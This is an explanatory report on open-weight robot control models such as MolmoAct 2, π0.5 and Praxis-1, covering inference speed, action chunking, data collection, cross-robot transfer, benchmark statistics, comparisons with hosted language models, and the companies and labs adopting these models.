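Good software can make a model much faster. With merged calculations and 4-bit weights in part of the model, π0.5 took 44 ms per chunk instead of 318. But this combination was available for only two of the 18 models, and only on Nvidia's computer. Optimisation can also change what the robot does. On some images, two optimised copies of π0.5 gave the gripper opposite commands, so one might drop a glass that the other would hold.

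### Moving without new images

Planning movements in longer chunks gives a slow model more time, but the robot reacts later. π0.5 plans 50 movements at once, so at 20 movements per second, the robot would act on one set of images for two and a half seconds.

MolmoAct 2 plans movements in chunks and cannot adjust a chunk once it starts, even if the arm bumps into something. Ai2 describes this as one of the model's two main weaknesses. A YAM hand moving at 20 cm per second would travel 20 cm before new images could change its path, far enough to push a cup off a table. The movement can also jerk where two chunks meet, because the model plans each one separately.

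The builder can have the robot carry out only the first ten of the 30 movements and then ask for a new chunk. This cuts the time available to a third of a second. The H100 could still keep up, but the Jetson without CUDA graphs could not.

*Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how chunk length affected a small model in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark where an arm attempts five tasks in a row. The arm completed an average of 3.68 tasks with chunks of five movements, 3.35 with chunks of 12, and 0.70 with chunks of 20. It also did worse with single movements, completing 2.25 tasks, because planning several movements together makes the motion steadier. The best length will differ for other models and robots, but a builder cannot simply lengthen the chunks until a cheap computer keeps up.

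### Data for the task

Fang and colleagues worked with Cortex AI, a robotics data company, to record their demonstrations for the YAM arms in two months. The 34,500 recordings last 720 hours, or about 75 seconds each. That is about 17 hours per working day, so several people must have steered robots at the same time. Rules limited how often the operators could retry a movement and how long the arms could stand idle.

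Teaching a robot one task takes far less work. Song and colleagues recorded 200 demonstrations for each of eight tasks, such as standing a fallen bottle upright. At 75 seconds per demonstration, the bottle task would take about four hours of steering, plus the time to lay the bottle back down between demonstrations.

Collecting data takes more work when the robot has to operate in many different places. For DROID, the large dataset for the Franka arm, 50 people across three continents recorded in realistic surroundings, including graduate students' homes. One researcher spent much of the project driving robots around in rented vans, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*.

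Builders can now download the DROID dataset, and owners of an SO-100 or SO-101 robot arm can use 184 hours of recordings that Ai2 selected from 377 contributors. The total supply of robot data is still small. Jayaraj cites an estimate from the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners that about 300,000 hours of robot manipulation data exist worldwide, compared with roughly a billion hours of video on the internet. Much of the most useful data also stays private because contracts limit what companies can collect in a customer's factory and reuse elsewhere.

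Simulation can supply some of the missing practice. Song and colleagues had 1,600 real demonstrations and automatically generated 14,400 more in simulation. Agility Robotics ran decades of simulated time in a few days to train a small controller for the body of its humanoid, Digit. Simulators are less reliable when a robot has to grip or push things, because friction and wear are hard to reproduce.

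The developer of 3we, an open wheeled robot, promised in *Open Robotics in the Age of Embodied AI* that users could switch from a simulator to the real machine by changing one word in their code. Another forum member objected that even a motion sensor drifts with temperature and humidity, and that nobody has the time or computing power to simulate every effect, so people choose which ones to simulate for each job. The developer agreed that the promise was too simple and that users would have to adjust the simulation for each task.

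### Moving a model to another robot

Ai2 says MolmoAct 2's other main weakness is that it works on only three robot setups. It works on those because Ai2 had already done extra training for them, and a builder with a different robot starts without that preparation. Recordings from each setup made up 30% of the robot data in pretraining, and Fang and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate version for each, using between about 1,150 and 2,300 H100 GPU-hours.

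The main difficulty is that the model's output is specific to a particular robot body. MolmoAct 2 outputs target angles for the joints, and the same angles put the hand of a longer arm in a different place. It can output up to 32 numbers per movement, enough in principle to control a robot with many joints, but its numbers for a humanoid's knee would be useless until it had trained on recordings of knees. Moving the camera causes a similar problem with the input, because a cup that hasn't moved appears in a different part of the image.

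Even accurate measurements of a robot do not fully predict how it will move. Jayaraj, who heads hardware engineering at the agricultural robotics company Four Growers, describes a small four-legged robot that turned cleanly to the right but dragged its feet when given the mirrored command. The code was symmetrical, but the legs carried the weight differently. Including a description of a robot's joints and motors in a model's input helps, but friction changes and tools wear down after the measurements are taken.

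Google DeepMind found that training on pooled data from many robots improved transfer in some settings. Song and colleagues found it less useful than training on many tasks with the target robot. On two simulated two-armed tasks, their small model opened a laptop in 38% of attempts after training on the target robot's data, against 20% after pretraining on other robots' data. For lifting a pot, the rates were 39% and 18%.

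Two tasks are not much evidence, and the researchers had 400 simulated demonstrations for each of 36 tasks, far more than most builders could record. Still, the result suggests that someone with plenty of data for one robot may gain more from a good general backbone than from a downloaded robot model. The researchers built their own model from an open image-and-text model with half a billion weights, and it did almost as well on CALVIN as a version with 7 billion.

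### Keeping the robot working

A robot that passes its tests may fail a month later even though nobody has changed the model. Jayaraj writes that on factory floors, cameras shift, grippers lose their stiffness, dirt builds up and the customer moves the fixtures that hold the parts. When a robot starts to miss, technicians compare the failed attempt with the last good one, looking for a change in position or motor current before they blame the model.

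A builder needs records that go well beyond video. A camera can show that a part fell, but it may not show whether the gripper slipped, the part arrived crooked or the safety system stopped the arm. Jayaraj argues that records of failures, their causes and their fixes teach a company more than clean recordings of success. He bases this on experience and gives no costs. Keeping such records clearly takes skilled people, and a model's developer cannot do it in advance for every site.

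The builder also needs a controller between the model and the motors. Industrial controllers typically correct the motors about 1,000 times a second, so if the model sends an arm 30 movements per second, the controller makes about 33 corrections for each movement. The controller also keeps the arm within its limits and can stop it. Smoothing a jerky command can make a foot or tool arrive too late.

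An emergency stop should work even if the software has crashed. On the 3we robot, the button cuts power to the motors through a relay that no program can override. Separate timers react if commands stop arriving for half a second, if the motor controller's software stalls for one second, or if the chip hangs for 1.6 seconds. The parts for the whole robot cost less than $500, so such protection can be inexpensive to buy, though someone has to design and test it. Certification and liability can add costs before a company sells a robot.

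### Whether varied hardware rules out a boom

When Meta published the weights of its first Llama language model in 2023, software teams could adapt it with tools they already had. Some people doubt that robotics will have a similar boom. The Industrial Brain argues that anyone with a credit card can rent a standard chip by the hour to train a language model, but training a robot requires a robot, and robots are not interchangeable. A controller trained on a UR5e arm from Universal Robots needs significant re-engineering before it works on a Fanuc CRX.

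That is true of those two arms, but builders can standardise hardware by choosing the same design. One supplier alone has sold more than 5,000 SO-101 arms, according to XLeRobot. Since these arms have the same joints and motors, a recording made on one person's desk can help train a model for another's. This let Ai2 assemble useful data from hundreds of people who had never worked together.

The software is also becoming more uniform. In about 18 months, robot datasets went from dozens of incompatible formats to a few common ones, Wang writes in *Open Robotic Data at Scale*. The LeRobot library lets a builder record demonstrations, fine-tune a model and run it on a robot. LeRobot now supports MolmoAct 2, and in July 2026 Nvidia announced that it also supports GR00T N1.7 and Nvidia's software for recording demonstrations. LeRobot also connects to Nvidia's simulators and to a collection of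 more than 350,000 real and simulated robot movements. A builder can therefore try several models without rewriting all the surrounding software. However, Nvidia acknowledges that data, simulation and computing can still be expensive and fragmented.

Two grippers can differ in strength even if they use the same file format. Robots also spread more slowly than files. People downloaded MolmoAct 2's files more than 400,000 times within weeks of its release, but some of them will have downloaded several files, and many may never have connected the model to a robot arm.

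Jayaraj sets a higher standard than downloads for robotics' Llama moment, which he writes will come when a team can adapt someone else's model, put the robot to work for a customer and still find out weeks later why it failed. LeRobot and the open arms make it easier to adapt a model, but they help much less with diagnosing later failures. The lack of standard hardware therefore matters most to companies that want to use machines they already own. A hobbyist or a new laboratory can buy one of the robots that MolmoAct 2 already controls, but a factory with Fanuc arms has to pay for its own recordings, tests and repairs.

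## How well open-weight models control robots

Simulators allow the fairest comparison of robot models, because every model can attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. Nvidia's RoboLab-120 consists of 120 simulated tasks, mostly picking up objects and placing them as a written instruction specifies. Most models make ten attempts at each task, or 1,200 in all. The table gives part of the ranking Nvidia displayed on 5 December 2026. "Complex" tasks are the 17 with the most steps and the hardest reasoning.

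| System | Weights (billions) | Success, all tasks | Success, complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | not listed | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | not listed | 57.1% | 50.6% |
| Lakeside | 5 | 51.0% | 42.4% |
| BiMind v0.5 | 8 | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Praxis-1 | 27.3 | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| FLUX 3 Action | 7 | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| Cosmic | about 0.35 | 42.3% | 31.8% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 16 | 36.8% | 25.3% |
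| π0.5 | 3.3 | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 3 | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 3.3 | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Open-weight models have improved quickly. π0, from February 2025, completes one attempt in twenty, and Praxis-1, from November 2026, almost half.

When Runway released Praxis-1, it published only four of these results (46.2%, 42.9%, 36.8% and 28.0%) and said that its model outperforms every open-weight VLA. By 5 December four systems ranked above Praxis-1, and one of them, BiMind v0.5, is a VLA. Runway's claim is therefore true only if BiMind's weights are private, which the leaderboard does not show.

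Cosmic combines small learned models with task and motion planning, a traditional method in which software searches for a sequence of steps and a collision-free path. It does about as well as FLUX 3 Action, though it also receives depth images. Cosmic has only a twentieth as many weights, so model size is a poor guide to success.

Nvidia has its own models in this ranking. Its staff run the tests in-house, according to the It Can Think newsletter article *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* In-house testing makes it hard for entrants to cheat, but Nvidia could still favour its own models. Its GR00T N1.6 scored only 7.2%, which suggests that the company has not done so blatantly.

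### How much of a gap is luck

Praxis-1 succeeded 555 times in 1,200 attempts and FLUX 3 Action 515 times, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. The standard error is the typical size of the difference that luck alone would produce:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of attempts. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the gap is about 1.6 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out luck. Praxis-1's 18-point lead over π0.5 is far beyond that threshold.

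The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and here they are not quite. A model that cannot tell a comb from a brush will probably fail all ten attempts at a task that depends on it. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of attempts:

n′ = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ measures how alike the attempts at one task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.3, the 1,200 attempts would tell as much about a model's general ability as 324 independent ones, and the uncertainty in its score would nearly double. Comparing two models task by task removes part of this problem, since both face the same hard tasks.

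The averages also don't show how results varied with task difficulty, which matters to a builder. FLUX 3 Action did slightly better than Praxis-1 on the simplest tasks, at 49.1% against 46.9%, and clearly worse on the complex ones. The gap on the complex tasks is 2.3 standard errors, but comparing three difficulty levels makes it more likely that at least one will show a large gap by chance.

Tests on physical robots are usually much smaller, because somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt. Nvidia calculates that measuring a robot's 90% success rate to within two percentage points either way takes about 1,030 attempts, and says that most published benchmarks are too small to distinguish two models reliably.

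### MolmoAct 2 against π0.5

The most striking result for an open model comes from such a small test. Fang and colleagues ran MolmoAct 2 on a Franka arm without training it further for the tasks, placing the outside camera at random and using objects the model had never seen. It averaged 87.1% across five tasks, against 45.2% for a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, the large Franka dataset. Each model had 15 attempts per task.

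In one task the arm had to put a pipette in a tray. MolmoAct 2 managed it 13 times and π0.5 five times. Wilson's formula gives the range of true success rates that fit such a count:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 13/15, n = 15 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range for MolmoAct 2 is 62% to 96%, which means it could fail anywhere from once in 25 attempts to more than once in three. The range for π0.5 is 15% to 58%. The ranges do not overlap, so MolmoAct 2 was almost certainly better at this task in this laboratory, but 15 attempts are too few to show whether it is good enough for a chemist.

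The 87.1% also includes partial credit for near misses, so it is not purely a rate of completed tasks. For example, MolmoAct 2 scored 62% over 15 attempts at moving several objects into a bowl, which would be 9.3 successes if each attempt had been scored only as a success or a failure.

They scored models on the cheap SO-100 arm in a similar way, giving a quarter of a point for reaching the object, half a point for picking it up and a full point for placing it. MolmoAct 2 averaged 56.7%, and a version of π0 that they had fine-tuned averaged 45.3%. The ranking varied by task, with π0 scoring 90% at putting a block in a box and MolmoAct 2 scoring 33.3%. SmolVLA averaged 2.3%, which shows why Brouze's hackathon team had to train it on its own demonstrations.

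Ai2 also hired an outside tester, Cortex AI, to fine-tune and compare five models on eight tasks that use two robot arms, such as hanging up tools and making popcorn. MolmoAct 2 scored 0.51, ahead of OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA) at 0.36 and π0.5 at 0.32, and came first in seven of the eight tasks. Fang and colleagues report that it averaged 50.1% over eight such tasks with 50 attempts each, compared with the same four models and with the same seven wins. The two reports almost certainly describe one experiment, so they are not independent evidence.

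Cortex AI was not a fully independent tester. It had helped record MolmoAct 2's training data and is listed among the paper's author affiliations. The test also used YAM arms, which MolmoAct 2 had already been trained on, while the version of π0.5 had been trained on the single-armed Franka. The 19-point gap is too large to be luck, but some of it may come from MolmoAct 2's earlier training on YAM arms.

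Other developers report beating the same competing models. *SPEAR-1*, from the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, describes an open-weight model that matched π0.5 on a Franka arm after training on far less robot data. INSAIT ran that test itself. A developer that runs its own test chooses the tasks, the camera positions and the version of the competing model, and any of these choices can determine which model does better.

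### Why one model scores both 97% and 21%

Fang and colleagues report results for MolmoAct 2 and π0.5 on several more tests.

| Test | Training for the test's own tasks | MolmoAct 2 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated | Yes | 97.2% | 96.9% |
| RoboEval, simulated, two arms | Yes | 44.3% | 40.5% |
| MolmoSpaces, simulated | No | 37.7% | 34.5% |
| MolmoBot, simulated | No | 20.6% | 10.0% |

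LIBERO supplies about 50 demonstrations for each of its 40 tasks, and a model trains on them before it attempts the same tasks. The researchers also picked the best of several saved versions of the model, which raises the score slightly if they chose it by its test results. GR00T N1.7 scores 97.0%. The leading models are all this close to the maximum, so LIBERO scores no longer show which is better.

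MolmoBot, Ai2's own benchmark, gives the model no demonstrations of its tasks and uses unfamiliar objects and rooms. Ai2's MolmoAct 2 picked up the object in 35.6% of attempts in the easiest version and 15.4% when the camera position varied. Each result comes from 1,000 attempts, so luck had very little effect. The model scored twice as high as its rival, but it still usually failed in these new places.

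Even the 20.6% average reflects lenient scoring, because three of the seven task types count any attempt in which the object was in the right place at some moment. Some robots then picked the object up again because the model did not recognise that it had finished, and others left it where it fell. In the basic pick-and-place task, MolmoAct 2 had the object in place at some point in 15.8% of attempts, but at the end in only 7.8%. Counting only the final position would lower the model's average over all seven types to 17.3%.

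Training a model on a task does not guarantee success either. MolmoAct 2 had trained on all eight tasks in the Cortex test and still scored 0.51. Fang and colleagues then tested the version of the model that estimates depth on four of these tasks under changed conditions. It scored about 62% under different lighting and 60% with reworded instructions, but only 26% when objects lay outside the area covered in the demonstrations. Each figure comes from about 20 attempts.

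### Tests that no single developer controls

*RoboArena* tries to remove the developer's influence. Volunteers at seven academic institutions choose their own tasks for a Franka arm and run two models on each without knowing which is which, as *RoboArena* (2025) explains. They then say which did better. Software combines these verdicts into a rating like those of chess players. On the usual scale, a model rated d points above another should win a comparison with probability

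P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In June 2026, Spirit v1.6, from a startup in Hangzhou, led with 1,924 points. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano followed with 1,881 and its DreamZero with 1,763, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. A lead of 43 points means winning about 56% of comparisons, and a lead of 161 points means winning about 72%. The rating doesn't measure how often either robot finishes the job, since a volunteer may prefer one failed attempt to another, for example because the arm touched the cup.

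Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) records that the volunteers had run 10,783 attempts in 3,883 sessions by 17 July. These are spread over many models, so a new model has few attempts. It Can Think reports that some teams that volunteered as judges often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, which can distort a ranking. The organisers now mark models with few tests, including Spirit's. Spirit has published a VLA, so an open-weight developer can plausibly compete for first place.

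RoboChallenge instead uses a fixed set of tasks. Its Table30 benchmark has 30 tasks on physical robots, and entrants fine-tune their models on the organisers' demonstrations. According to *RoboChallenge* (2025), recordings of every test will be public, so outsiders can check the scoring. In February 2026, DM0 led with a 37.3% success rate, while π0.5 reached 17.7% and π0 9%, according to Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*. These scores predate Praxis-1 and MolmoAct 2, but they still show that LIBERO scores are a poor predictor of performance on physical robots. π0.5 was trained for the tasks in both tests, and its success rate fell from 97% in LIBERO's simulator to 18% on Table30's physical robots.

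PhAIL, a test run by a group of companies, focuses on one commercial picking task. Four VLAs were trained on the same 352 demonstrations and ran on the same hardware. Small visual changes that a human operator would not notice turned a partly working robot into one that barely worked. Every item in the test had appeared in the training data, whereas a warehouse receives new products all the time.

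### The gap to closed systems

Ai2 says that MolmoAct 2 outperforms "capable proprietary robotics models". Its main rival in the robot tests, π0.5, has public weights, and Fang and colleagues themselves call it open-weight. The other models in their tests on physical robots also have public weights. Fang and colleagues did beat two closed systems, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but only at answering questions about images, which did not involve moving a robot. The three rivals Runway chose are also all open-weight.

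Closed robot models have also had some impressive results. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that, in its own proof of concept, a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That figure isn't directly comparable with Praxis-1's 46%, because the humanoid handled car parts on a production line, while Praxis-1 was tested on 120 different tasks in a simulator. Gemini Robotics 2.5 does not appear on the RoboLab leaderboard.

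General-purpose hosted models have also become serious rivals. In September 2026, an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the results were astonishingly good after five rounds. These models typically control robots by writing code.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a larger test with a simulated Unitree G1. Each model practised every task five times, kept its notes and code, and then made ten attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra never failed at the toy piano or the abacus. But nine models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

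In a test by the robotics company XDOF, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks on physical YAM arms, with 30 attempts per task. Its predecessor had completed 19.6% two months earlier. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Astra unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. MolmoAct 2's score of 0.51 came from the same kind of arm but different tasks, and MolmoAct 2 had trained on demonstrations of each of its tasks.

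A few comparisons test language models and specialised robot models on the same tasks. In RoboColiseum, a simulated test from autumn 2026, four hosted language models beat the robot models at following instructions and judging space. All four lost to the robot model Paimon at tasks such as opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. The two leaders on RoboLab-120 are also language-model agents, though Nvidia does not list which models they run on.

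Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one index. By 23 November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places, ahead of every specialised robot model. Playground puts the odds of Astra outscoring π0 on the same benchmark at about 100 to 1, but π0 dates from 2024 and is now easy to beat. Astra and Fable were both released in November, so their lead is also very recent.

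The best hosted models are therefore ahead on average, but specialised models can still be better at difficult physical movements and are much cheaper to run. On the hardest tasks of one physical benchmark, the leading language model completed one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in usage fees. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot that had to select the right object. The model succeeded in 90% of attempts, at about $5 per attempt, while traditional control software succeeded in 30%. Running an open-weight model on the builder's own computer costs only electricity and wear.

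### Repeating a task thousands of times

A robot that packs 1,000 parts a day with 96% success fails 40 times. If a worker needs two minutes to clear up each failure, that is 80 minutes of work a day, which a factory might accept. At 51%, the score in the Cortex test, the robot would fail 490 times and need more than 16 hours of help, so it would be quicker to pack the parts by hand.

Trying again helps if the robot detects its mistake. If each attempt succeeds 96% of the time, independently of the other, only 1.6 tasks in 1,000 would still fail after two attempts. But the second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first, such as a part lying outside the area covered in training. The MolmoBot results also show that a model may not detect when it has succeeded. A separate sensor, such as a scale under the box, could check whether the part has arrived.

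Showing that a robot is reliable takes far more attempts than the published tests contain. If a robot completes n attempts without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. MolmoAct 2 put an apple on a plate in 15 out of 15 attempts, which rules out only failure rates above roughly 20%. To show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a builder would need about 3,000 successes in a row. At 75 seconds each, that would take more than 62 hours, and the builder would have to start again after changing the model or the gripper.

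How reliable a robot needs to be depends on how much damage a failure does. A robot that tidies toys can drop one in ten and still be useful, because it can pick up the dropped toys later. But a laboratory robot that misplaces one test tube can ruin an experiment that took weeks.

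## Who has entered robotics using open-weight models

Most known projects based on open-weight robot models are prototypes, pilots or research, and it is hard to find one that has become a product on sale. This is consistent with the greater reliability that products need. A robot that fails half the time can still win a hackathon or help in a laboratory, but few customers would pay for it.

Nobody keeps a register of robotics projects that use open-weight models, so people who say these models have made robotics more accessible tend to cite activity on Hugging Face, which is easy to count but hard to interpret.

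### What datasets and downloads count

Hugging Face hosted 58,000 robotics datasets in May 2026, about fifty times as many as at the end of 2024. They made up about 6% of all datasets on the site, which passed a million that month, according to AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026).

The two counts may not be comparable. The 2024 figure, 1,145, comes from AI World's *From the bottom to the top* (2025), which included only datasets with at least 200 downloads. If the later count has no such threshold, part of the growth comes from the change in method. But growth was still fast by AI World's method, which gave 26,991 robotics datasets in December 2025. Text generation, the second-largest category, had about 5,000.

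Many people upload several datasets. In September 2025, Cadene and colleagues counted more than 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format from about 2,200 contributors, or roughly seven each. At that rate, 58,000 datasets would come from about 8,000 people. Most of the datasets are small. The 1,222 that Fang and colleagues selected for MolmoAct 2 average 31 recordings and about nine minutes of data per dataset.

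A single project can add several datasets to the count. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) describes a test of seven controllers on 12 tasks with cheap SO-101 arms. The researchers published the recordings as three datasets, the third of which repeats the other two in a different format. The controllers succeeded in 23.2% of 3,118 attempts. Recordings of failures are useful for research, but they add as much to the total as recordings of a working robot.

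A dataset also doesn't show whether its owner ever used an open-weight model. Builders record demonstrations before they train anything, and the recordings can train any kind of controller. Cadene and colleagues found that LeRobot users uploaded ACT, a small single-task model, more than any other model. Training ACT requires free software and a cheap arm, but no robot foundation model. Their figures are from 2025, before MolmoAct 2, so users' choices may have changed. Still, the figures are a strong reason not to credit open weights with all the growth in datasets.

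Downloads are better evidence of who has entered robotics, because a person who downloads a model at least intended to look at it. But the 400,000 downloads in MolmoAct 2's first weeks cover the model "and its associated artifacts" (Ai2, June 2026 newsletter), which include datasets and the tokenizer. The count may also include repeat downloads, since a rented computer that starts with an empty disk may download the same weights again for every training run.

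Hugging Face (2026) says in its spring report that automated systems inflate the download counts of small models and that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Half the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads in all, so MolmoAct 2, with 400,000 downloads, attracted unusual attention. That total does not measure how many people were still using it in the autumn.

### Prototypes and research projects

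Individual cases are better evidence because they show what a builder took from an open model and what they had to add. Binh Pham, who won the San Francisco hackathon, added voice control to MolmoAct 2. Ai2 mentions no plan to sell the robot.

Pham built his robot as a weekend hobby project, but he works as a robotics software engineer at LiveKit, which makes software for live audio and video. Spencer Huang, Nvidia's director of product for robotics, says that people no longer need a PhD to enter the field, and Brouze's student team supports that. But Brouze had trained models before, and Pham already had robotics experience, so their robots show more about how quickly people with some skill can now build a prototype than about what a complete beginner can do.

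The Cong Lab at Stanford's medical school came to robotics from gene editing. Its researchers use CRISPR, a method for changing DNA at a chosen place, and want to automate their lab work. In their pilot, an arm running MolmoAct 2 moves samples between stations and operates bench equipment. The researchers fine-tuned several general robot models to their workflow and found that MolmoAct 2 had "strong potential", according to Ai2. Ai2 gives no success rate or estimate of the time saved, and the lab isn't selling a robot.

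Ai2 also says the pilot began early in 2026, but it did not publish the weights until 5 May. The laboratory therefore started as Ai2's research partner, and the public release cannot explain its entry. The other models the laboratory tested may well have been open, since a laboratory can rarely fine-tune a closed one.

Open weights mattered more to the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. To build SPEAR-1, its researchers took an existing vision-language model with 3 billion weights and added a network that estimates how far each point in an image is from the camera. They trained the combination on roughly 200,000 example questions about positions and distances. Then they attached a control module and trained it on robot demonstrations. INSAIT says it used about a twentieth as many demonstrations as some competing models did.

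The researchers could not have done any of this with a hosted model, because they had to change the network itself. The work produced a published model but no product. The institute also had expert staff, including Luc Van Gool, one of SPEAR-1's seven authors, who has worked on computer vision for decades. The downloaded model saved these researchers an expensive stage of training, but they already knew how to do the rest.

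### Companies that adopt an outside model

Most of the companies with a product to sell were already making robots before they adopted an open model. *Physical AI Open Models and Frameworks Advance Robots and Autonomous Systems* (Docca, 2026) lists several users of Nvidia's models. Docca writes for Nvidia, so this is the supplier's account.

| Company | Nvidia model | What the company does with it |
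|---|---|---|
| NEURA Robotics | GR00T | Trains it further for its humanoid and service robots |
| ROBOTIS | GR00T N | Fine-tunes it with simulated data and runs it on its own hardware |
| AgiBot | Cosmos Predict 2 | Generates video of what a robot's actions would lead to, for training controllers |
| IntBot | Cosmos Reason 2 | Interprets social cues, so that a robot knows when to speak |
| LEM Surgical | Cosmos Transfer | Generates artificial training data for a surgical robot |

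Only NEURA and ROBOTIS use the open model to move a robot. Both companies and AgiBot were in business before Nvidia published GR00T N1 in March 2025, so open weights may have made their work cheaper but did not bring them into robotics.

LEM Surgical comes closest to a finished product. US regulators have cleared its Dynamis system, and surgeons routinely use it in spinal operations. But Docca describes Nvidia's hardware as part of the next version, and the Cosmos model produces training data rather than guiding the instruments. AgiBot sells thousands of robots, but Docca does not say how many run controllers trained with Cosmos.

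Jiafei Duan, one of MolmoAct 2's developers, says π0.5 is the open-weight robot model that industry uses most. The AI Economy's *Ai2’s MolmoAct 2 Steps Out of the Lab and Into the World* quotes him but names no company that uses π0.5. Companies have little reason to announce which free model their products use, so there may be more commercial users than are publicly known.

Other developers start from open data. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) describes a robot model whose developers gathered about 446,000 records, before filtering, from four public collections, including one from AgiBot, a competing robot maker. Even with this free data, the developers still needed to record more, and they used 6,000 hours of recordings from their own H1 robot, more than eight times what Ai2 collected for the YAM arms.

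The evidence is thinnest for vehicles and drones. In January 2026 Nvidia introduced Alpamayo, a set of open models, simulators and datasets for self-driving cars, but Docca's article names no car maker that has built on it. The nearest case is Caterpillar, a long-established maker of heavy machines, which uses Nvidia's open Nemotron language models for a voice assistant in its cabs. The assistant answers operators' questions and can adjust safety settings, but the article does not describe it as driving. Small drones have had free autopilot software for more than a decade, so a new drone company has less need for a downloaded model.

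### Two companies sell most humanoids

The leaders' share of the humanoid market would probably have fallen if open weights had let in many new companies, but two Chinese companies supplied most of the humanoids shipped in 2025. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) cites estimates from the research firm Omdia that Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000 of about 15,000 worldwide. The American companies Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most. The bank Barclays put China's share of humanoid deployments that year at about 85%.

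The market then grew quickly, though estimates of its size differ. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports worldwide shipment counts of 19,100 humanoid robots from Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research. A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% in a year, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).

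Estimates of China's share vary just as much. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) both use IDC's data. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the 77.9% figure counts robots delivered in China, while the 95% figure counts robots made by Chinese companies. Another count, in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), puts Chinese makers' share above 97%.

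Counterpoint's shares for individual companies appear in 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*. AgiBot had 43%, Unitree 31%, Galbot 5%, UBTech 4.4% and Leju 2.9%. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

where each s is one company's share in percent. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and one with 100 equal sellers scores 100. The five shares give about 2,860, and the smaller companies can add only about 40 more. The US merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

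AgiBot and Unitree together had about 74% of shipments, compared with more than two-thirds in 2025. The figures come from different research firms, so the small rise may not be real, but they don't show newcomers taking share from the leaders.

These shipment figures do not show that open weights have failed. The market leader uses an open Nvidia model. More than 60% of the humanoids shipped went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, and only 13% to manufacturing. A robot that dances at a shopping centre has little need for a model that can find objects. Laboratories that buy a Unitree robot may also run another developer's open model on it, so one company's success in hardware can help others enter with software. The figures also leave out robot arms, which most of the small teams use.

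Investors are putting large sums into companies with robots or models of their own. In July 2026 Humanoid, which wants to put human-like robots in factories, raised $152 million (SiliconANGLE, *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories*, 2026). In October Physical Intelligence had no revenue but was negotiating to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to Dina (*Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, 2026). In November the Paris startup Genesis AI raised $500 million for its Eno robot (Dina, *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot*, 2026).

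Physical Intelligence publishes its model weights but keeps its robot recordings private. Its valuation suggests that investors expect data, staff and customers to be very valuable even when competitors can download a model. They may be wrong, and because the company has no revenue, it is poor evidence of what it takes to succeed.

### Other reasons for newcomers

Cheaper hardware explains the growth among hobbyists at least as well as open weights. Cadene and colleagues list a pair of SO-100 or SO-101 arms at about €550 and ALOHA, an older two-armed research robot, at about €21,000. More than half the datasets in LeRobot's format came from the cheap arms, which produced 9,126 datasets with about 137,000 recordings. The more expensive Franka Panda produced only 588, but with 927,000 recordings. One would expect this pattern if many people with cheap arms had joined a field of large laboratories,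 and they could have done so with ACT.

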